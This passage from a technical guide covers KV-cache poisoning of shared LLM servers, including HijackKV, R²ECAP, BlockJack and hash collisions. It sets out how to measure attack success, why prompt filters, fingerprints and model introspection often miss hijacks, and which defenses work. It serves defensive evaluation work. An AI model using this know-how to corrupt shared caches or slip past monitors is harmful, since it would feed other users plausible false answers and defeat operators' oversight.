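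If a test finds no effect, the tester also needs to show that it could have found one. Yamamoto and Matsuura included a kind of flip they knew could ruin the output, and it did at two of the three places they tried. For a shared cache, the tester can plant state from a completely different text and check that the answer changes.

### What the controls measure

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happens when there is no attack. Five controls cover the main alternative explanations. The first four results in the table come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. In those tests, the server recomputed none of the reused state, except in the first row.

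| Control | What the tester runs | What it measures | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | The victim's prompt with an empty cache | The model's ordinary mistakes | 73% of answers correct |
| Reuse of benign cache | The same prompt, with state stored during an ordinary request | Damage from reuse itself | 58% of answers correct |
| Random context | The same prompt, with state stored after random tokens | The effect of an arbitrary disturbance | Target answer in 0% of cases |
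| Plain misinformation | The same prompt, with state stored after a readable false statement | What an attacker can do without an automatic search | Target answer in 23.5% of cases |
| No cache | The question without any stored text or state | How often the model gives the target by itself | On GPQA, models sometimes chose the target |

Full recomputation applies the clean re-run to every test question. For the untargeted rate, however, the tester should compare attacked answers with answers under benign reuse, since reuse alone changes some answers. Accuracy fell from 73% to 58% under benign reuse, so reuse changed at least 30 of 200 answers. The true number may be higher, because a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer without affecting accuracy.

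The optimized HijackKV text and the random text were both 32 tokens long, but the optimized text always produced the target, so the number of extra tokens cannot explain its success. The plain misinformation was about three times as long and still worked much less often.

Plain misinformation is also an easy first test, since it requires no attack software. If the true success rate is 23.5%, twelve questions give a 96% chance of seeing the target at least once. One hit on an invented name that never appears in the other controls would be good evidence that one user's text can affect another user's answer. But a run without hits would not show that the system is safe, because an optimized text can succeed where a plain one fails.

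The no-cache control matters most for multiple-choice questions. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, the target for each GPQA question was the option after the correct one, so a model could choose it by chance. In a hypothetical test, a model chooses the target on 20 of 100 questions with no cache and on 46 under attack. The attack moved at least 26 answers to the target, and the tester can find out whether it moved more by comparing the two sets of answers question by question.

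If the stored passage contains the target, as in R²ECAP, the tester also needs a run with the same passage encoded alone, to measure the effect of the visible text.

### Changes between identical runs

Some answers change when the tester repeats a test exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that limited numerical precision can change an answer even when the software always picks the most probable token. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

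*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, running on vLLM, received the same prompt by itself and in several batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the single-prompt answer from the 58th token onward. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched. The test shows that such changes can happen, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

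*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports how often items switched between right and wrong across runs with the same instruction. At most 1.5% switched on two short classification tasks, but up to 9.8% switched on GSM8K, a set of math word problems with longer worked answers. A tester should therefore expect more noise on tasks with long answers.

This noise can be as large as the effect under test. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's study, a flip changed 17% of the answers to requests that the system prompt told the model to refuse. Grouping the requests into different batches without a flip also changed 17%. The researchers kept this noise out of their main comparison by using the same conditions before and after the flip. When they ran both passes without a flip, the outputs were identical every time.

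A tester should do the same, and run the benign test at least twice to see how many answers differ. If 10% of answers change between benign runs, an untargeted rate of 12% is hardly evidence of an attack. This noise affects targeted rates less, because an accidental change rarely produces one particular answer unless the question offers only a few options.

### Counting successes and reporting uncertainty

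The tester should keep one row per question, with its answer under every control and under attack. The tester must also fix the number of tries per question in advance. An attack that works in 30% of single tries has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, so a "best of ten" rate is not comparable to a single-try rate.

A rate measured on 200 questions is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how much it could have varied by chance with the selection of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the usual formula on small tests. The formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. If all the attacks succeed or all fail, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals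 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either success or failure. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 178 successes in 200 questions, p is 0.89 and the interval runs from 83.9% to 92.6%. The table gives intervals for some HijackKV results, assuming each result covers all 200 HotpotQA questions.

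| Condition | Successes out of 200 | Targeted rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random context | 0 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| Plain misinformation | 47 | 23.5% | 18.2–29.8% |
| Attack, CacheBlend's choice of tokens | 178 | 89% | 83.9–92.6% |
| Attack, no recomputation | 200 | 100% | 98.1–100% |

At 89%, the usual formula gives almost the same range, 84.7% to 93.3%. The choice of formula matters mainly for smaller tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in attack tests.

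Both formulas assume independent trials. Ten questions about one passage, or ten runs of one question, give less information than ten separate cases. Yamamoto and Matsuura's first trivia test had 2,760 trials, from 92 questions with flips in 30 places. Only 19 trials turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and all 19 were on the same two questions. Their interval for the share of changed answers that were harmful therefore ran from 0% to 100%. With 2,160 questions, it narrowed to between 40% and 76%. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the places, a method that suits any test with repeated questions or passages.

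### What the 94% in HijackKV means

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. That matches the untargeted average across the 48 attacked results in their main table (94.3%), but the targeted average is 90.3%. The targeted rate reached 94% in only 16 of the 48 results, nine of them from servers that recomputed nothing. The lowest targeted rate was 75%, for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD with EPIC's choice of tokens.

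Even the lowest figure is high, so the attack is still a threat after the correction. But an operator who wants to know the risk of a particular false answer should quote 90% rather than 94%.

"In a single attempt" means that the attacker plants one text for each question, but only after a long automatic search on a local model. R²ECAP reports that this search took about 800 seconds per question in its own tests. At that speed, preparing texts for 200 questions would take about 44 hours. A tester would need to allow for that time, so the quicker test with plain misinformation is a sensible start.

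The 48 results also share questions across different models and reuse methods, so they aren't independent experiments. A confidence interval that treats them as 9,600 independent trials (48 × 200) would make the average look far more precise than it is.

### Why a second team got different numbers

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* includes a re-run of HijackKV by a separate team. The targeted rates were much lower, and they varied widely:

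| Model | GPQA | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 42% | 18% |
| GLM-4-9B | 68% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 49% | 37% |

The spread on GPQA is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were selected. With 100 questions, the Wilson interval is about 1% to 7% for Gemma and 58% to 76% for GLM. The rates for Gemma and Qwen are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the attack failed to steer these two models toward the target.

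The two sets of HijackKV tests do not estimate comparable quantities, so comparing their results cannot show that the original results were exaggerated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They write about jailbreaks, but the same conditions apply here.

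| | Original tests | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions with a supplied text that contained the answer | Graduate-level science questions and programming tasks |
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Stored text | Part of the supplied text | A response written before the victim's request |
| Length of answer | An option or one to three words | Up to 1,024 tokens |
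| Search for the attack text | Longer | Shorter |
| What counts as success | The target answer, if it differs from the unattacked answer | Any answer that matches the target, or a program with the target behavior |

The difference in task is probably the most important. When a model answers a question from a supplied text, the attacker has an obvious place to interfere and the output is only a few words long, whereas a program has to run and show one specific fault. The shorter search could also have lowered the rates, since Zhang and colleagues found that more search steps improved success up to a point.

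The R²ECAP paper's comparison with HijackKV also does not isolate the quality of the two attack methods. The paper uses the same symbol for the retained response in both attacks. If the text really was the same, adding HijackKV's optimized tokens before it reduced success for Gemma on GPQA from 73% to 2%, which would be surprising. If the text was different, R²ECAP may have had the advantage of a retained response that already contained the target. Researchers who propose a new attack also have little incentive to tune the older one they compare it with.

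The re-run shows that HijackKV's success depends heavily on the model and task, so an operator of a coding assistant should not assume a 90% success rate. It does not show that the original question-answering results were wrong. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same models and questions, with the same stored text, scoring rule and computing time.

### From a success rate to the risk of an attack

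All of these rates assume that the altered state is already in the cache and that a victim uses it. For a complete attack, the estimate is

chance of success = chance of insertion × chance of reuse × targeted success rate

When estimating the chance of reuse, testers should count only victims who ask roughly the question the attacker prepared for, because the measured success rate applies only to them. Many other people may use the same handbook page to ask about something else.

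The table compares three kinds of passage because popular ones are hard to insert and rare ones are seldom reused. It uses the 89% targeted rate from the HotpotQA test, but the insertion and reuse figures are invented for illustration.

| Passage | Insertion | Reuse for the targeted question | Targeted success | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2% | 95% | 89% | 1.7% |
| Moderately shared | 30% | 50% | 89% | 13% |
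| Rare | 90% | 3% | 89% | 2.4% |

This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view that moderately shared documents are the best targets. If the attacker has no copy of the model and the targeted rate falls to 37%, as it did on Llama-3.3-70B, the estimate for the moderately shared passage falls to about 6%.

A low chance of success per attempt can still add up to a substantial risk, because an ordinary user can try again. Ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, though. For example, a server that always keeps a clean copy of the passage would defeat all ten. One successful insertion can also affect several victims. To estimate the expected number of false answers, an operator should replace the chance of reuse with the average number of matching requests that arrive before the server removes the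 entry.

An operator can estimate the insertion and reuse figures from the server's logs, by checking how often a passage is missing from the cache and how many requests later reuse it for similar questions. Outside researchers have to guess these figures. Measuring them is usually more valuable than testing the attack on more questions. For the moderately shared passage, varying the targeted rate across its interval of 84% to 93% changes the final estimate only from 12.6% to 13.9%. If the chance of insertion could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the estimate ranges from 1.3% to 13%.

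## Detecting a hijack when the text looks normal

Controlled tests show how exposed a deployment is. The operator also has to detect attacks on the live service. Many operators already filter the text of incoming requests, but checking only the victim's request does not help against representation-level manipulation. To detect it, the operator has to examine the answer, the request that created the cache entry, or the model's internal state.

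### Why a filter on the prompt fails

Suppose a filter reads a complete request x, made up of the question about the state containing Dallas and the page from the geography handbook. In a hijack, the attacker changes the cached state and leaves x alone. The filter gets the same input as in the clean case, so it must return the same verdict. If it has a random element, the probability of an alarm must be the same:

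P(alarm | x, hijacked) = P(alarm | x, clean)

Because this holds for every request, the filter's detection rate on hijacked requests equals its false-alarm rate on the same requests without a hijack. A filter that flags 2% of innocent requests will catch only 2% of hijacks, and a stricter setting that caught half the hijacks would also flag half the innocent requests. A more capable filter has the same limit, because its input doesn't contain the information it needs. Stripping invisible characters from the request doesn't help, since the attacker added none.

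In real traffic, a filter may seem to do better than this. If attackers mostly target medical questions and the filter flags medical questions more often than others, hijacks will be more common among flagged requests than among the rest. But the filter is responding only to the topic, and it would flag the same questions if nobody had attacked them.

The argument also assumes that the filter computes its verdict from the text alone. A filter that is itself a language model may reuse state from the shared cache, which lets an attacker hijack it too. This is how the code checker missed a malicious package after a hash collision.

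### What the answer can reveal

An output filter has a better chance of detecting a hijack, because a successful hijack changes the answer. It can catch the cruder effects, such as a missing closing tag, content the operator has banned, or the gibberish that often follows a flipped exponent bit.

"Sacramento" passes all of these checks because it is fluent, harmless and the right kind of answer to a question about a state capital. Zhang and colleagues chose false target answers that were just as plausible, so most of their successful attacks should look normal too.

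To catch a plausible wrong answer, the operator has to check its content. For example, a second model with an empty cache could read the handbook page and judge whether it supports the answer. The page names Austin, so "Sacramento" should fail. This check could work on the questions Zhang and colleagues used, because each came with a text containing the answer, but they did not test it. It would work less well for answers that depend on long reasoning or on facts missing from the supplied text.

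Flagging answers the model is unsure about is a poor substitute. In the trivia test by Yamamoto and Matsuura, a flipped bit did harm only on the 11% of questions the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. Flagging all of these would produce about 1,100 alarms per 10,000 answers to catch about 31 errors. It would produce about as many alarms when no bit had flipped. HijackKV would probably evade this check more easily, since in some tests it produced the false answer to every question, including those the model normally answers reliably. Asking the model several times doesn't help if each attempt uses the same contaminated state.

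### Inspecting the request that created the entry

In HijackKV, the attacker's text passes through the service once, in the request that fills the cache, so a text filter can help there. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability would probably catch the unrelated word fragments in the published example, but it might also flag source code, encoded data or a language the model handles poorly. The attacker could write readable text instead, but plain misinformation worked much less often than the optimized text. A search that also rewarded readable wording might work better than plain misinformation.

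The filter has to cover everything the model processed before the passage, including earlier turns and the model's reasoning. It can ignore later text, which cannot affect the passage's state.

The one published screening test of R²ECAP left out the most suspicious text, the reasoning that came before each response. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* applied a prompt-injection classifier that the company ProtectAI released in 2023. It flagged 1% of the retained responses, all on the science questions. The omitted reasoning argues from an altered version of the task, so a reviewer who compared it with the original question could notice the change.

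The researchers conclude that plain-text inspection cannot detect the poisoning, but results from a single classifier cannot establish this. A prompt-injection classifier looks for hostile instructions, whereas the retained response contains a wrong answer or a faulty program. For programs, running tests would be a more suitable check. The 1% detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless responses, it cannot distinguish them from poisoned ones. The researchers recommend inspecting the prompt, the intermediate reasoning and the final response before storing the cache, but they did not test this.

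### Comparing cached state with recomputed state

The operator can also look for the hijack in the cache itself, by computing the state of a passage again and measuring how far the stored version differs. A simple measure is

deviation = ‖cached − recomputed‖ / ‖recomputed‖

If the recomputed vector is (4, 3) and the cached one is (4, 1.5), the difference has length 1.5 and the recomputed vector has length 5, so the deviation is 30%.

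With position-independent reuse, the size of the deviation is a poor way to tell attacks from ordinary use. Changing only the text before a passage changes the passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the cache, a deviation of about 20% was enough to change the model's output. They measured that change by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of token probabilities. If the probability of "Austin" falls from 73% to 38% and that of "Sacramento" rises from 27% to 62%, the distance is 0.35.

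An alarm set at 20% would therefore go off for nearly all benign reuse, while one set above 50% would miss many changes large enough to affect an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse entries that deviate beyond a safety threshold, but did not test what that threshold should be.

The models still answered most questions correctly with benign reuse, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that such reuse usually ruins answers. The direction of the change matters as well as its size, because a 30% shift toward "Sacramento" and a 30% shift toward something irrelevant give the same deviation.

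The measure works much better when the expected deviation is close to zero, as with exact prefix caching or when the server encodes each passage alone. On a server that stores state from live requests, the operator can also keep the expected deviation low by recomputing the entry from the full text of the request that created it. A mismatch suggests tampering, a wrong lookup or a software fault. A match shows that the stored numbers are intact, but a HijackKV entry would also match, so the operator still has to read the earlier text.

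### Why exact comparison rarely works

Even without tampering, two computations of the same state rarely match in every digit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order can depend on the type of processor, the software and how many requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

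In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the most probable token. They note that special software can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware. An operator who controls both machines could then require an exact match. Otherwise the operator has to measure how much honest runs differ and set the alarm threshold above that level.

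Comparing only the largest numbers in each hidden state also reduces mismatches from rounding, because values near zero are the most sensitive to it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states from 2,000 queries with recomputed versions. Among the 128 largest numbers in each state, 99.5% had the same exponent in both versions, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

A checksum avoids the problem because it checks whether the stored bytes have changed. Yamamoto and Matsuura recorded a checksum when the server stored each shared block and verified it before each use. This caught all 120 flips they injected, with no false alarms. However, a checksum cannot detect an entry that was already contaminated when the server stored it, as in HijackKV.

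### Fingerprints of the computation

Researchers have developed compact records of internal state for a related purpose, letting a customer check that a provider runs the promised model. TOPLOC stores a 258-byte code for the 128 largest values in the final hidden state, once every 32 generated tokens. Storing all the final hidden states for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes in Llama-3.1-8B. A verifier later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values.

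Ong and colleagues set the alarm at more than 38 mismatched exponents out of 128, together with limits on smaller differences.

| What differed between the two runs | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the processors or the attention software | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The second row is the most relevant to hijacking because the verifier did not have the text that influenced the answer. One of the hidden instructions was a short order to praise tacos. A cache entry that carries an attacker's text might cause a similar mismatch, but Ong and colleagues did not test one.

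They report no false alarms or misses, but they chose the limits after analyzing the errors in the same experiments, so detection may be less accurate in a new deployment. They also expect minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. On a server with position-independent reuse, ordinary requests would probably cause alarms too, because their state also differs from a full recomputation.

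Activation-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues developed, compresses hidden states with a random projection. After only two output tokens, it distinguished a model with weights reduced to four bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

Token-DiFR needs only the output tokens and the random seed. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise and calculate

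δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Here ℓ is a token's score in the trusted model, g is its noise, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would pick, and c marks the token the server reported. Suppose the temperature is 1, the scores of "Austin" and "Sacramento" are 5 and 2, and their noise values are 0.3 and 0.8. The totals are then 5.3 and 2.8, so δ is 0 if the server reported "Austin" and 2.5 if it reported "Sacramento". A δ of 2.5 is far more than rounding would normally cause.

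Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected the four-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also reliably detected a lower-precision cache, a wrong seed and a slightly raised temperature within a few thousand tokens. The temperature change was harder to detect on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model when the honest runs came from two types of processor, because those runs differed more.

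All of these faults affect the whole output, whereas a hijack may change one word. After the model writes "Sacramento", the rest of the sentence may follow naturally, so the later tokens look normal. A δ of 2.5 on one token in 300 raises the average by only 0.008. The standard version of Token-DiFR also caps large values to limit the effect of rare outliers, which would limit the effect of a short hijack too. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to rare, large differences. An operator looking for hijacks should examine the largest single differences as well as the average.

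Random spot checks can easily miss a rare hijack. If a hijack affects one request in 10,000, a check of 100 random requests has only about a 1% chance of including an affected one. Random checks are better suited to finding a misconfigured server, which gets every request slightly wrong. To find a hijack, the operator would do better to check requests that reuse state from another customer.

The reliability of a fingerprint depends on who controls the server. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the proper model and submit a valid fingerprint. Someone who controls the serving code could do the same after a hijack. A customer who has only contaminated a shared cache can't do this, so the fingerprint would reflect the state the server actually used.

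A user of a hosted open model can try a partial check for a hijack without access to the server. The user sends requests at temperature 0, which removes the random noise, and compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The user also needs the complete prompt, because differences caused by hidden system instructions would look like a hijack.

### Whether the model notices

Another approach is to ask the model whether something has interfered with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts", then added concept vectors to their hidden states. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with capital letters before its own output could have revealed the concept. The models sometimes identified injections correctly, but far from always.

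*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asked the model a similar question, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and scored separately whether it claimed to notice something and whether it named the right word. Both studies told the model in the prompt what to look for. A user asking about Dallas gives no such hint, so the results do not show that a model would warn the user unprompted.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested something closer to a cache attack. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it built the KV cache for the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept, so the only trace of the steering was in the cached state.

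When asked directly, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect such a change raised these to 39.9% and 0.8%. Other wordings and models gave very different results. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean cases that the model reports as clean, so guessing gives 50%.

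| Model | Question | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Direct | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Direct, with the document | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague, with meaningless filler text | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct, with the document | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct, with the document | 37.9% |

The same document helped both Qwen models and made the Llama model worse than guessing. An operator would therefore have to tune the question for each model and test it again after every update.

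Even a false-alarm rate of 0.8% is too high for routine monitoring. If 100 of a million requests were hijacked, asking the question would detect about 40 of them, at the 39.9% detection rate, and raise about 8,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to injected state. Injection hardly changed the answers to simple factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on factual questions that the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect on the model's report, so a model may fail to report damage that doesn't resemble a concept, such as a flipped bit. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test state contaminated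 by another user's text.

The injection was more evident in the model's hidden states than in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. When they injected a concept, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last layers. With the best prompt, they could also often identify which of nine concepts was injected from the hidden state at layer 62. They identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

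This suggests that monitoring hidden states could work better than asking for a written answer. The monitor might be a probe, a small classifier trained on examples of altered and ordinary states to tell them apart. A probe that recognizes a few known steering vectors may miss a new vector or a contaminated passage. The operator should test it on attacks left out of its training and measure false alarms on ordinary traffic with the same kind of cache reuse.

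### What to log

None of these signals is reliable enough on its own to establish whether a hijack occurred, so an investigator will usually have to reconstruct what happened. They can do this only if the server recorded the necessary details when it answered.

| Record | What it should contain | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Token IDs of the complete input and output, original images or recordings, random seed and sampling settings | Check the input and run the request again |
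| Origin of cache entries | For each reused block, its tokens, its cache key, the request and customer that created it, and the time | Find the text or event that shaped the state |
| Model files | Hashes of the weights, graph, configuration, tokenizer, serving code and steering files | Compare the deployment with trusted copies |
| Active hooks | Each function that could change hidden states, its layer, its strength and who installed it | Find vectors that file hashes would miss |
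| Computing environment | Processor type, software versions, number format and batch | Judge how much difference rounding can explain |

For each cache entry, the log needs an identifier for the request that computed it, separate from the cache key, because two customers who send the same prefix without a salt produce the same key. The log also needs the entry's tokens, because after a hash collision they differ from the victim's.

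The request that created an entry may have reused older entries. If request C reused a passage from request B, and B had reused a passage from request A, then A's text may have affected C's answer. The log should let an investigator follow this chain back to text that the model processed without reused state.

Most of this data takes little space. For 2,000 generated tokens, the IDs take 8 KB at four bytes each, and the TOPLOC codes take about 16 KB. But the complete KV cache for 2,000 tokens takes about 625 MiB in a model built like Llama 3.1 70B. An operator can therefore log the origin of every entry but will have to limit full copies of the cache to suspicious cases and a small sample.

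Operators have to keep the log of a request until every cache entry it created has expired, and then long enough for users to report a problem. They should store the log on a separate machine, since an attacker who controls the serving code could otherwise alter it. Access to the log needs strict limits because it will contain customers' text and show whose requests shared state.

With these records, someone investigating the answer "Sacramento" can look up the handbook page's cache entry and find that another user's request created it that morning. They can read the text that came before the page, then replay both requests on an isolated server. If the replay produces "Sacramento" and a clean re-run produces "Austin", the state left by the earlier request caused the wrong answer. If both produce "Austin", the investigator can next check the record of active hooks and any saved copy of the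 cache.

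## Choosing protections and weighing their cost

No single protection blocks every way an attacker can reach a model's state. The simplest ones change which requests may share a cache, so an operator should decide on those first and then consider whether checking the cached numbers is worth the overhead.

### Ending cache sharing between users

Giving each user their own cache stops HijackKV, R²ECAP and hash collisions between users. A semantic cache is a separate store, so the operator has to divide it by user as well.

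The protection cache isolation gives also depends on where the provider draws the boundary. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI isolates caches by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google Vertex AI by project. None of these boundaries would protect an employee from a colleague inside the same one, as in the shared handbook example.

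Isolation also does not protect against memory corruption. For each request, a server keeps a block table listing the memory blocks that hold that request's cache. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) corrupted an entry in this table so that the victim's request read a block belonging to the attacker's request. The prompts and cached vectors were unchanged, and the fault came after the cache lookup, so separate caches would not have prevented it. In tests on 248 medical scenarios, 5.2% to 41.1% of answers, depending on the model and the judge, recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the question. Wang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack physically with Rowhammer.

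Isolation reduces performance more when different users have more text in common. Earlier research cited by Pennas and colleagues found that 9% to 60% of requests shared a prefix with another request from the same user, and up to 30% shared one with a different user's request. In their own tests, isolation had almost no effect on performance when users repeated only their own prompts, but it reduced the cache hit rate to zero when users shared prompts only with each other.

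### Salts for each tenant

An operator can isolate tenants with a cache salt, without giving each one a separate pool of memory. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, this optional salt is hashed into the first block's key. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt changes every key in the prompt.

The salt protects a tenant only if the attacker can't use the same one, so the server should assign it based on the customer's authenticated account and ignore any value the client sends. The salt should also be random and secret, like the starting value of the hash chain.

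Yamamoto and Matsuura report that vLLM has enabled prefix caching by default since version 0.6.0, while salts remain optional. An operator who changes neither setting shares the cache among all tenants.

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting a unique session identifier early in the prompt. With prefix caching, the identifier works much like a salt and needs no server support, but it also stops a user's next session from reusing cached results for the text after it.

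Neither method carries over automatically to position-independent reuse, where the salt has to go into the key of every passage.

### Selective isolation with CacheSolidarity

CacheSolidarity is designed to keep most of the savings from sharing cache entries. It labels each entry with the user who created it. When a second user reuses a sequence of entries, it flags the last one they have in common. Other users can still reuse the entries up to that point, but not later entries that belong to someone else.

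Pennas and colleagues built it against timing leaks, in which an attacker guesses another user's prompt and learns from a fast response that part of the guess was right. It increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30% compared with full isolation. It stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted prefix caching, averaged over five workloads. The checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request.

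These results don't show that CacheSolidarity protects against hijacking. It lets the first reuse by another user through before it flags anything. Reconstructing a prompt usually takes many guesses, but a hijack needs only one victim. CacheSolidarity can also suspend isolation when the server is busy, because queues then hide the difference between fast and slow responses, but a contaminated entry works just as well under those conditions.

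It could still hinder an attacker who times responses to find a free slot in the cache. But it works on exact prefixes, so it would need changes before it could protect a position-independent cache.

### Keys that cover everything the state depends on

Strong cache keys address the collision flaw in older versions of vLLM. For services with several tenants, an older version of the vLLM documentation advises using the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 instead of Python's built-in hash. It estimates the overhead at about 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or roughly 6 milliseconds for a 50,000-token prompt. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a developer measured a lower time of 3.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.83 for the built-in function. Prefilling a 50,000-token prompt takes far longer, so there is little reason to choose the faster hash on a shared server.

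No hash function can make up for input missing from the cache key. The key should cover the tokens, all the text before them, and anything else that changes the cached state, such as image data, a steering vector or a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights for a particular task). Including all the earlier text stops HijackKV, but it means going back to prefix caching.

A semantic cache needs a different check, such as comparing the first tokens of the saved answer with those of a fresh one. In LaCache, the defense by Liang and colleagues, the model can continue from the tokens it has already generated if they differ from the saved ones. With a 20-token check and a 400-token answer, a valid match still saves 95% of the generated tokens, but the model must process every question.

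### Encoding shared documents alone

An operator who wants to keep position-independent reuse can encode each document alone, which shuts out HijackKV.

*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for this kind of reuse, now creates reusable caches in a separate step, from the document alone. Its developers adopted this method after noticing a privacy problem. They had put a name before a document and stored only the document's part of the cache, but the model occasionally reproduced the name when a later request reused that part.

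When a document is missing from the cache, the server should answer the request normally, discard the document's state afterwards and queue the document to be encoded alone. CacheBlend's implementation saves the state from the live request, which the server must not do. Encoding the document separately adds one prefill per document, but reusing the cached state soon saves more work than that if many requests use the document.

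The larger drawback of encoding documents separately is lower accuracy. *DARIC* describes two remedies, either fine-tuning the model to work with documents encoded this way, which is expensive, or recomputing some of the entries. Separate encoding also doesn't protect against hostile text inside a document, so the operator must still control who can add documents to the shared collection.

### Recomputing more of the cache

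Selective recomputation weakens HijackKV, but removing most of the attack's effect requires high overhead. Zhang and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which tokens to recompute. The hybrid rule combines the methods of EPIC and CacheBlend, and the attention rule picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Overhead is relative to the hybrid rule with 20% of tokens recomputed.

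| Reused tokens recomputed | Targeted success, hybrid rule | Cost, hybrid rule | Targeted success, attention rule | Cost, attention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

At the 80% setting, the attack still succeeds in 11.5% to 13% of cases, at about 3.5 to 4 times the cost of the 20% setting. If each rate comes from 200 questions, as in the main tests, the two rules differ by only three questions, too few to say that either is safer.

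The hybrid rule's overhead rises by about 0.84 for every additional 20% of tokens recomputed. If that trend continued, recomputing every token would raise the overhead to about 4.4 and stop the attack completely. An operator who recomputes 80% would therefore keep only about a fifth of the savings from reusing passages, and roughly one attack in eight or nine would still work. It makes more sense to stop reusing the passages than to recompute that much.

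The attention rule at 20% offers the best tradeoff in the table. It uses 15% more resources than the hybrid rule and cuts the attack's success rate from 73% to about 50%. It could be worthwhile as an additional layer, but not as the only protection between strangers.

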